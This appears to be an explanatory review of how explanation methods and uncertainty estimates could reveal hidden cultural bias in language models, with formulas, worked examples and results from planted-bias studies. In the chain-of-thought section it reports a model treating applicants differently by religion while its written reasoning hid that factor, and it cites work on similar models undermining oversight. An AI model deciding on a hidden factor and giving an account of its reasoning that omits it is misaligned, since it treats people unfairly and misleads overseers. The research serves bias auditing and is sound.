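# Explainable AI and uncertainty quantification as tools for finding hidden cultural bias in AI systems

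## Cultural bias in AI systems, and what explanations and uncertainty estimates measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting text, mostly from the internet and books. Cultures have produced very unequal amounts of this text, so a model learns more facts about some countries than about others and picks up the habits, values and judgments of whoever wrote the most. Researchers call this cultural bias, a systematic tilt in a model's knowledge, defaults, values or decisions toward some cultures over others.

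Most tests for cultural bias check for a bias that somebody already suspects. In *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2024) proposed two families of tools for finding biases that nobody suspects. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that describe in human terms what led a model to its output. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) covers methods that quantify how unsure a model is of an output. Both are used for much more than finding bias, so it helps to know what each method returns before asking whether it can reveal bias.

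Cultural bias in AI systems is well documented. Wysocki (2025), in *Hidden Algorithms of Culture*, reviewed 17 empirical studies of general-purpose chatbots and found that the chatbots reflect and reinforce Western cultural patterns. Several of the studies tested models as old as ChatGPT 3.5, but 2026 tests of newer models still find a similar Western bias. Researchers agree less on what they are measuring. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, read 20 papers from 2025 and judged that a quarter of them never define the bias concretely and only 45% give a clear reason why the behavior is wrong. These percentages are rough because the sample was small, picked by hand, and coded by one person.

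### Four forms of cultural bias

The simplest form of cultural bias is missing knowledge. A chatbot that can plan an American Thanksgiving dinner may answer poorly when asked what a family in West Java serves at a wedding. *Exploring cultural commonsense in multilingual large language models* (Binegde and Zhang, 2026) tested 15 models on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, and reported a performance gap of 64.2% between high-resource cultures (those with plenty of text to learn from) and low-resource ones.

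A model can also answer for the wrong country even when it can give the correct facts for the right one. For example, someone in Germany who asks in English how unemployment insurance works may get the American rules, with no indication that they are American. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 such questions that named no country. When instructed to give a single answer, the models used a US framework in 74.5% of answers to the English questions and China's framework in 53.3% of answers to the same questions in Chinese. The default therefore changes with the language of the question and need not be Western. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found a similar but narrower default for currency. In its tests, models asked for financial facts gave the amount in US dollars about 80% of the time.

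Values and taste differ from facts because, as *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) explains, a value is a principle for judging and guiding behavior. Suppose a young woman in Lagos asks a chatbot whether to marry a man her parents oppose, and the advice, without stating anything false, puts her wishes well ahead of her family's. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of 840 pieces of advice on personal dilemmas, found that three leading models were on average more individualist than survey respondents in the ten countries it covered. The gap was widest in Nigeria, but the models were less individualist than respondents in Japan and on dilemmas about authority at work.

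Cultural bias has the most direct consequences when it shifts decisions about people, such as when an employer uses a model to score job interviews. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao and colleagues (2025) gave two models anonymized interview transcripts from India and the UK, and both models scored the Indian ones lower on hireability. The two sets of interviews came from different people, so the gap could reflect a penalty for speaking style, a real difference in the answers, or both.

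These forms overlap. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) asked six models everyday questions about food, family and leisure, each with four equally valid options from four different cultures. When the prompt named no culture, the models picked the British or American option about 35% of the time, after correction for how often each culture appeared. An even spread over the 12 cultures would give those two about 17%. Naming the user's country helped, but the models then picked that country's option in only 43% to 57% of cases, and in 50% to 66% when the prompt also asked for something locally familiar. This suggests that the bias is not only an assumed default. The rest could come from missing knowledge, or from a preference that persists even when the model has the facts.

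Wysocki sorts biases differently, by the kind of group or tradition they concern: civilizational, racial and ethnic, national, or religious. Sorting by what goes wrong in the output is more useful for judging tools, because an examiner can check a factual claim about a wedding in West Java against an answer key but has no answer key for advice about marriage.

### A shift, an unfairness, and who would notice

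"Bias" can be a neutral term or an accusation. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define it neutrally, as deviation from a standard, so the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. The car may show no bias when measured against driving in Pittsburgh, but it is biased when measured against driving across the United States, because it has learned one city's customs.

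Descriptive bias is a consistent shift in a system's output when some attribute of the input changes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Biases in the Blind Spot* and leave open whether any given shift is improper. Normative bias is a shift that is also unfair or harmful, and calling it that requires a moral or legal standard, which measurement can't supply. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and complained that such papers often measure something without explaining which behavior harms whom, and why. Deciding whether a shift is unfair can be difficult. Kruspe gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient's sex or race is relevant to some conditions and should have no influence on others. Explanations and uncertainty estimates can therefore provide at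 most evidence of a shift, and a person has to judge whether it is unfair.

Whether a bias is hidden depends on who is looking. An American who asks about unemployment insurance and gets US rules sees a good answer, but the same answer is useless to a reader in Germany, who may not realize it. Wysocki, drawing on work by Andre Lewis, notes that designers tend to overlook or take for granted the biases of their own society. Developers also often keep their training data private, as Danks and London point out, so a user who sees only the finished system may have no way of knowing that the data were lopsided. A Nigerian user might quickly notice a bias that an auditor in London never thought to check for. An unanticipated bias is therefore one that the person examining the model did not suspect beforehand and has no ready-made test for.

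That is different from an unverbalized bias, Arcuschin and colleagues' term for a factor that shifts a model's decisions but does not appear as a reason in its written reasoning. Even a bias as unsurprising as gender bias can go unmentioned there.

### What explanation methods return

A model that scores job interviews from 1 to 5 might give 2.4 to an applicant from Pune who said "I passed out of college in 2019" and "I did the needful". In Indian English, these are ordinary ways of saying "I graduated" and "I did what was required". Each method below would give different information about that score.

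Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) frames this as how much the output would change "if an input token were absent" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The crudest method deletes one word at a time and reruns the model; others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. Each word in the transcript then has a score. The examiner doesn't have to suspect anything in advance, but must recognize what a high score on "needful" might mean. Deleting single words can also mislead when two phrases carry the same information, because removing either one changes little.

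LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods that use a surrogate model, a small, simple model that imitates the large one near a single case. LIME makes many copies of the transcript with different words removed, collects the large model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation is the weight each word gets in that sum. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who worked together. Suppose the score is 3.0 with neither Indian phrase, 2.9 with only "passed out", 2.8 with only "did the needful", and 2.4 with both. Adding "passed out" first lowers the score by 0.1 and adding it second lowers it by 0.4, so its share is the average, −0.25. The same calculation gives "did the needful" −0.35. Together the shares account for the whole drop of 0.6, including the part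 that appears only when both phrases are present. A transcript with hundreds of words has too many combinations to try, so practical tools approximate, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that both methods do so.

A counterfactual test changes one attribute of an input, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. Here the examiner would replace "passed out of college" with "graduated from college" and compare the scores. Averaging the differences over many such pairs gives the attribute's average effect. For yes-or-no decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues report this effect as the acceptance rate with the attribute minus the rate without it. Such a test gives more direct evidence of cause than a gap between two groups of people does. But a person or program must first propose the attribute, and holding the rest fixed is difficult. The program that Arcuschin and colleagues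 used to write variations sometimes produced unlikely people, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

Concept scores measure the influence of ideas a person can name, such as "formal speech" or "Indian English", rather than of individual words. In TCAV, a standard method, the examiner collects examples with and without the concept, then finds the direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that separates the two sets. The score is the share of cases in which a small push in that direction would raise the output. An examiner who doesn't think to test "Indian English" gets no TCAV score for it. Some newer models have the concepts built in. The design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* splits the score of each output token into contributions from named concepts and a remainder that belongs to none of them.

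Ranking training examples by influence shows where an output came from. The method estimates how much the output would change if a given document had been missing from the training data. For the Pune applicant, the top-ranked documents might be British career-advice pages. The method requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test what information they contain. If a probe can tell Indian from British speakers using the activations alone, the activations contain that information, but it may not have affected the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the causal gap of probing. Training a probe also requires labeled examples, so the examiner must already have the category in mind.

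Chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before or with its answer. It is the easiest explanation to get and read, but it may omit factors that affected the answer. In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that was identical except for a sentence about religion. Its written reasoning never cited religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval and as an insurmountable concern in the rejection. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat written reasoning as one more output to monitor, not as a record of what the model computed.

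### Where an uncertainty estimate comes from

One way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to use its output probabilities. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a tester with access to these numbers can see how the probability is divided among the options in a multiple-choice question. Free-text answers are harder to interpret because the same answer can be worded in different ways. For example, when asked what people in Ethiopia usually eat for breakfast, the model may split its probability between "porridge" and the local name for the same porridge, which makes it look uncertain even though both answers mean the same thing.

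Repeated sampling gets around this. The tester asks the same question 20 times with some randomness turned on and counts how often the answers agree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes methods that first group answers with the same meaning, so that two names for the same porridge count as one answer. The tester can also compare answers from several different models (an ensemble) instead of repeated answers from one, but this takes several times as much computation.

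Rewording the input with a synonym or paraphrase tests whether the answer stays the same when it should. Song, Ji and Shi (2025) build a measure on this idea in *Inv-Entropy* and use a search algorithm to find varied rewordings. But a rewording can change the question. For example, "breakfast" and "morning meal" may not mean the same thing everywhere.

The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it how sure it is, as a percentage. Kruspe warns that models asked this way are often overconfident.

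### Three formulas

Most of these routes end in a set of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ possible answers. Entropy turns the set into one number:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If a model assigns a 25% probability to each of four answers, the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible for four options. With 97% on one answer and 1% on each of the other three, it is about 0.24 bits. If the model is certain of one answer, the entropy is zero, even if that answer is wrong.

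One number can hide two very different situations. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the data, and more data would not remove it: Ethiopian households really do eat different breakfasts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. With $M$ models, each giving its own probabilities $p_m$, and with $\bar p$ as their average, the usual split is

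$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each model's probabilities lie from the average. Researchers read the average entropy as aleatoric and the disagreement as epistemic. Take two models and two possible answers. If both models say 50–50, the total is 1 bit, all of it average entropy. If one is certain of the first answer and the other is certain of the second, the total is again 1 bit, but now all of it is disagreement. When ensemble members agree, the disagreement term vanishes, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes, and that holds just as well for two models that learned the same mistake from similar text.

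Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split between irreducible and reducible uncertainty is a modeling convention and not a fact about the data. For example, if a model's only information about users is that they are Ethiopian, the variety in their breakfasts looks like irreducible noise. With each user's region and religion as well, the model could learn to predict some of that variety.

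Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

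Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its average confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 75% (45 correct), a gap of 0.15. On the other 40, its average confidence and accuracy are both 60% (24 correct), so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where 0 means perfect calibration.

An overall figure like that can hide a cultural gap. Suppose 30 of the 60 high-confidence questions were about Britain and 30 about Ethiopia, with the same 90% confidence on both, and the model got 27 of the British questions right and 18 of the Ethiopian ones. It would be perfectly calibrated on Britain but off by 0.30 on Ethiopia, and a tester would see this only by sorting the questions by country. ECE also requires an answer key, which the marriage question from Lagos doesn't have. A tester can still compute the entropy of the advice, which measures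 how much the answers vary but not whose values they favor.

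## The argument that these tools can reveal unanticipated bias

Researchers usually test a model for bias with a benchmark, a set of questions about groups or stereotypes chosen in advance. Kruspe objects that these sets concentrate on a few familiar subjects, such as gender, race and religion, and may reflect the blind spots of the people who wrote them. The questions are also easy to recognize. When she gave ChatGPT items from StereoSet, a collection of stereotype tests, it immediately identified them as being about bias. A model's good behavior on such items is therefore weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests.

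Kruspe gives the example of an ordinary request to ChatGPT for a story about two friends, one tall and one short, and their careers. She interprets the story as biased about height, a bias that few people consider and that would not appear if someone asked the model directly what tall and short people are like. She worries that the same association could affect hiring. One story is weak evidence, because the model could have assigned the careers that way by chance. Swapping the heights across many stories would show whether height made the difference, but only someone who had already thought of height would run that test. Kruspe therefore looks for warning signs that don't require knowing in advance which biases to test for.

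She limits herself to methods that work from outside a finished model, because most users can't retrain a large model and many developers keep theirs closed. This rules out gradients, linear probes and concept scores. The remaining methods are rewording the input, sampling repeatedly, comparing several models, asking for a confidence estimate, deleting or replacing words, fitting surrogate models, and prompting for written reasoning.

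### Bias as hesitation

In proposing uncertainty quantification, Kruspe assumes that biased text is only part of what a model learns about a subject, and that other text contradicts it, sometimes by naming the bias and arguing against it. A model trained on both should give unstable answers.

The applicant from Pune used the phrase "did the needful" in an interview. If the training data included both British career advice that treats the phrase as an error and thousands of Indian business letters that use it normally, the model might score the interview 2 on one run and 4 on the next. An examiner who had never heard of Indian English would still see the spread and could look for the cause. With 10,000 scored interviews and time to read 100, the examiner could start with the 100 least stable scores.

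Kruspe also assumes that a bias would not surface every time the same model answers, so repeated sampling should catch it. She thinks it "fairly unlikely" that models with different training data and designs would all have the same bias, so comparing their answers should reveal disagreement. For models that state their own confidence, she suggests splitting the task into steps and asking for a confidence figure at each step, which might show where bias entered.

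She cites earlier work on other kinds of neural networks, including one project that used disagreement within an ensemble to reduce bias in web search rankings. As of 2024 she knew of nobody who had used uncertainty to look for unanticipated bias.

### An influence that should not be there

The part of the argument about explanations doesn't assume anything about how mixed the training data are. If an explanation lists the factors that drove an output, a user may notice one that should have had no influence. For example, someone reviewing a hiring recommendation for an accounting job could see "tall" near the top of the list and recognize the problem, even if they had never suspected that height played a role.

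The methods differ in how much the user must already suspect. Kruspe proposes running large sets of counterfactual edits to legally protected attributes, such as changing "man" to "woman", but someone still has to choose the attributes. She contrasts these with adversarial edits, where a program searches for the smallest change of any kind that has a large effect on the output. If replacing "did the needful" turned a rejection into an offer, the examiner would learn about a bias that nobody had listed.

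Surrogate models can capture joint effects, so they could help when age and marital status each have little effect on a decision but a large effect together. Kruspe considers this especially useful for finding intersectional bias, which affects people who belong to several groups at once. She also suggests varying the instructions in a prompt to see whether asking the model to be fair changes its output. She expects a model's written reasoning to expose some biased steps, but not reliably.

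Users would still have to judge for themselves whether an output is biased. Kruspe imagines an interface that offers alternative translations when the target language marks gender, or highlights the parts of a patient's record that influenced a diagnosis. She accepts that this demands close attention, and that users have prejudices of their own and may miss a bias even when shown the evidence.

The paper proposes these methods but doesn't test them. Kruspe sketches an experiment that would give a model a hidden instruction to act as a biased persona, then check whether the tools expose the bias to someone who can't see the instruction. She also warns about false alarms. A model may be uncertain because a request is beyond its abilities, and an unexpected influence may have nothing to do with bias. She knew of no way to separate these causes.

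### Explanations built on uncertainty

Kruspe treats explanation and uncertainty as separate methods, but some researchers want to combine them. In *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, an early call to do so, Seuss (2021) imagined a system that reports a person as 30% likely to be sad and explains that the estimate is uncertain because a hand covers the mouth. His argument concerned trust in AI systems, not finding bias.

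Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, go further and build the explanation out of uncertainty estimates. They work with counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar case that would have had a different outcome: "with a slightly higher income, you would have got the loan". Programs usually find these by searching for the nearest case on the other side of the decision. The nearest case can be absurd, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience. One of their remedies is to search for

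$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; p(c^{*}\mid x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{EU}(x)\approx 0$$

where $c^{*}$ is the desired decision and $\mathrm{EU}$ is epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement within an ensemble. The alternative case must receive the desired decision with high probability, and the ensemble members must agree about it. Since they tend to disagree where training examples are scarce, the condition steers the search away from people unlike anyone in the data. In principle it could reject an unlikely invention such as the Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation from the loan experiments described earlier.

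These tools are relevant to bias because models that are equally accurate overall can still treat the same person differently. Sokol and colleagues suggest that comparing uncertainty-aware explanations across such models could reveal patterns in their behavior and "support fairness audits". Their experiments did not test this. They used tabular data and no language models, and measured the quality of the explanations, not whether anyone used them to find bias.

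The method may make cultural bias harder to find. Applicants from a culture that barely appears in the training data are likely to differ from most others in the data, so a search that avoids uncertain regions may also avoid realistic cases from that culture. Uncertainty estimates can also be low where they should be high. Sokol and colleagues point out that a standard linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from its decision boundary, even in regions with no training examples. Its confidence could therefore be highest for the people least represented in the training data.

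### A default that never varies

The assumption that bias shows up as uncertainty fails when a model gives the same biased answer every time. Suppose a tester repeats the earlier question about unemployment insurance, asked in English by someone in Germany, 20 times. If 11 answers describe the American system and 9 the German one, the entropy is about 0.99 bits, close to the maximum for two options, and the tester would notice that the model's answers vary between countries. If all 20 describe the American system, the entropy is 0 bits, so the measure shows no uncertainty. Yet the second model is worse for this user because it never gives the right rules.

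The same thing happens with an ensemble. Suppose three models give the American answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. Their average is 0.65, and the disagreement term comes to

$$H(0.65) - \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[H(0.95)+H(0.95)+H(0.05)\bigr] \approx 0.934 - 0.286 \approx 0.65 \text{ bits}$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of two options with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$. If the third model also gives 0.95, both terms are 0.286 and the disagreement is zero. Replacing the only model that gave a different probability with one that has the same American default as the others removes the warning.

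Near the end of her paper, Kruspe concedes that the methods may miss a bias that is strongly overrepresented in the training data and the model. This is a large concession for cultural bias, because overrepresentation is one of the main ways it arises. Her assumption about mixed data is most plausible for stereotypes that people argue about in public. For example, people have written plenty of text claiming that women are bad at mathematics and plenty disputing it. But hardly anyone has written against the assumption that a question about unemployment insurance comes from an American.

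High entropy can mislead as well. If a model asked for a dinner idea suggests pasta in 11 answers and curry in 9, it also scores 0.99 bits, but nothing is wrong with it. A model that suggests pasta every time may be more worrying. An examiner could instead look for questions on which the model's answers are suspiciously consistent, but would first have to know that people's answers to those questions vary.

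### How often one model contradicts itself

Measurements of whether real models behave more like the 11–9 case or the 20–0 case are mostly discouraging for the sampling method. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that members of a graduate computer science class collected by asking models each question 50 times. On a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated itself less and was about as accurate.

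GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence at the top of the range. Agreement correlated with correctness in every model and test, though never strongly (the rank correlations ran from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). The results show that a model can repeat a mistake consistently. Because the questions were in science and mathematics, they leave open how often this happens with cultural facts, which a later section discusses.

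The most relevant evidence on culture comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday chatbot requests. Some answers leaned toward religion and tradition and others toward secular reasoning; some stressed economic and physical security and others personal expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. GPT-4o was 80% to 91% accurate on human-labeled examples.

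People's values varied widely within every country. When answering in English, the models fell almost entirely at the secular and self-expressive end, a range that matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional answer, and only 30% included one that stressed security. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help. A tester who measured uncertainty by comparing a few samples would therefore often see little variation in the model's values.

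The models could still produce the missing answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, without saying which values, coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for security. They used this prompt to collect better training data. An auditor could use it to find what a model's usual answers leave out, by comparing them with the ones it writes on request. This would keep the advantage of Kruspe's idea, that the auditor would not have to list the values in advance, but it measures the difference between answers to two prompts instead of uncertainty.

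### Whether different models share a bias

An ensemble could still work if the models' blind spots differed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using questions from two public leaderboards that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

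Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same kind of job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, that share would have been about 0.3%. Some of the difference is legitimate, because a poor match for the job should rank low with every model. But an applicant whom all the models undervalue for the same bad reason would get the same low rankings, so comparing the models would not reveal the problem.

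Raw agreement between models needs some correction, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score that compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

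Suppose two models each put 90% of their probability on the right answer to four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 for the right answer plus 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3 for a wrong one, or about 0.813. If they instead agree with probability 0.90, their similarity score is about 0.46, where 0 means they are no more alike than chance and 1 means they agree completely. Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An auditor who assembles the best models from several companies may therefore be choosing the models least likely to expose each other's errors.

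Some of the better evidence for the ensemble idea comes from tests of local knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But there were only five questions (1.6%) that no model answered correctly, and most of those were awkward cases, such as one that depended on a document the models didn't have. On nearly every question that some models got wrong, at least one other model gave a different answer, so disagreement would have flagged almost all the errors.

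Flagging disagreement between models would also have flagged much else. The models split on 67% of the questions, so a reviewer would have had two-thirds of the test to check and no indication of which side was right. Part of the disagreement came from weak models. The lowest scorer got 57.7%, while Manrique and colleagues found that the four strongest gave very similar answers. The researchers knew that models in the minority were sometimes right because the test had an answer key. An auditor looking for an unanticipated bias would have no such key and would see only that the models differed.

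Answers to open-ended requests are harder to compare. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, converted answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar content. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers warned that ensembles may not give real diversity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that these scores are less striking than they seem, because two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief.

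Some convergence remained under the stricter comparison. Pairs of the original answers exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues sorted as expressing different ideas. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to compare with, so nobody can say whether the models overuse the image.

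Because the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues includes people, it is better evidence that models share a cultural tilt. All 21 models leaned the same way in English, so an ensemble of them would show little disagreement about values. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward answers that favored tradition and security. Asking one model in several languages may therefore produce more useful disagreement than asking several models in English.

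Even when models disagree about culture, the disagreement may be harmless. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) had Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapt 60 English mathematics problems for pupils in India, Pakistan and Italy. All three models chose the same name, food or other detail in only 33.5% of cases. Much of the disagreement was harmless, such as whether Sarah became Giulia, Sofia or Chiara. Meanwhile, 77 of 101 mentions of currency in the Bengali problems used the Bangladeshi taka, although the prompt had said that the pupils were in India.

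An auditor who ranked every detail by disagreement might read through many Italian first names before reaching the taka. But the currency error was not uniform, so it could show up in the entropy. If the other 24 mentions had all used rupees, the pooled entropy would be about 0.79 bits, high enough for an auditor to notice if they had thought to count currencies separately.

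## Can explanations expose a bias the user does not know about? Tests with planted biases

Unlike uncertainty estimates, explanations can expose a bias even if a model gives the same biased answer every time. But someone has to notice that a factor in the explanation should not have influenced the answer. It is hard to check whether people notice this in an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its biases. If an examiner reads a hundred explanations from a hiring model and finds nothing wrong, the model may be fair or the explanations may have failed to expose its bias.

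Researchers get around this by planting a bias. They train a model to depend on something irrelevant, confirm that it does, and then show its explanations to people who don't know what to look for. They can also train a second model without the bias. If the explanations look just as suspicious for the second model, they are useless as a warning. (The next section covers planted biases as a test of uncertainty estimates.)

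### A hospital tag in an X-ray

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set the pattern for these tests. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a text tag one hospital prints on its images. The tag is a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

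They used three image tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In each task they added a signal to the training images of a single class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The signal was a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had come to depend on the signal, they measured how often adding it changed the prediction:

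$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x+s)=j \,\bigm|\, f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for image $x$, $s$ is the signal and $j$ is the class that carried it in training. Suppose a model places 200 hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty group. If pasting the tag onto them moves 180 into that group, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

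They then tested three classes of explanation: feature attribution, concept scores from TCAV, and rankings of training images by influence. The four attribution methods all use gradients to map the pixels that mattered. The simplest shows the gradient itself. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative values as it works backward through the network.

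To compare maps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The main scores for the hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: biased model's map and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
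| Tag: normal model's map and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: biased and normal models' maps, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: biased model's map and an ideal map showing only the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: biased and normal models' maps, on images without the blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

When a biased model is given a tagged image, its map highlights the tag. But the maps also highlight the tag, only somewhat less clearly, when the model does not use it. With the plain gradient on dog breeds, the normal model's maps even matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the biased model's did (0.71). An engineer who happened to examine a tagged image and saw the tag highlighted would have a reason to run a further test, but could not conclude that the model used the tag.

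The third row of the table is about an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her to the bias. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity, which suggests that three of the four methods gave visibly different maps for biased and normal models even when the tag was absent. Only Guided Backprop gave similar ones. The engineer, however, has no normal model to compare hers with, and nothing in the maps themselves shows that they are unusual. Even with a second model she might be misled, because two normal models trained from different random starting points can also produce different maps.

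None of the four methods located the blur well. The blur covers the whole background, and someone looking at a map that highlights scattered background pixels can't tell that sharpness is the problem.

Concept scores detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the examiner tested for them by name. When the examiner tested only concepts that a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, biased and normal models received similar scores. ACE, a method meant to find concepts without anyone naming them first, cuts images into segments and treats the segments as candidates. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

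Rankings of training images had a similar limitation. If the engineer chose a tagged X-ray, the most influential training images included more tagged ones. This is a strong clue, but to find it she would have to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the results had in common. A standard quality check could mislead her, because it measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class, and that share rose when the model was biased.

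### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some were told about possible spurious signals and others were not. Participants saw one kind of explanation or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

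| Explanation shown | Not told, normal model | Not told, biased model | Told, normal model | Told, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that knew about the possible signals and had concept scores rejected the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore judged all the tools ineffective for a user who doesn't know what to look for.

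That conclusion is fair if the goal is for users to reject the biased model, but the explanations had some effect on uninformed users. They gave the biased model a 4 without an explanation and a 3 with any of the three kinds. With training images, they also gave the normal model a 3, so the lower rating reflected general caution. But with SmoothGrad maps and concept scores, they rated the normal model a point higher than the biased one, so something in those explanations made them less comfortable with the biased model.

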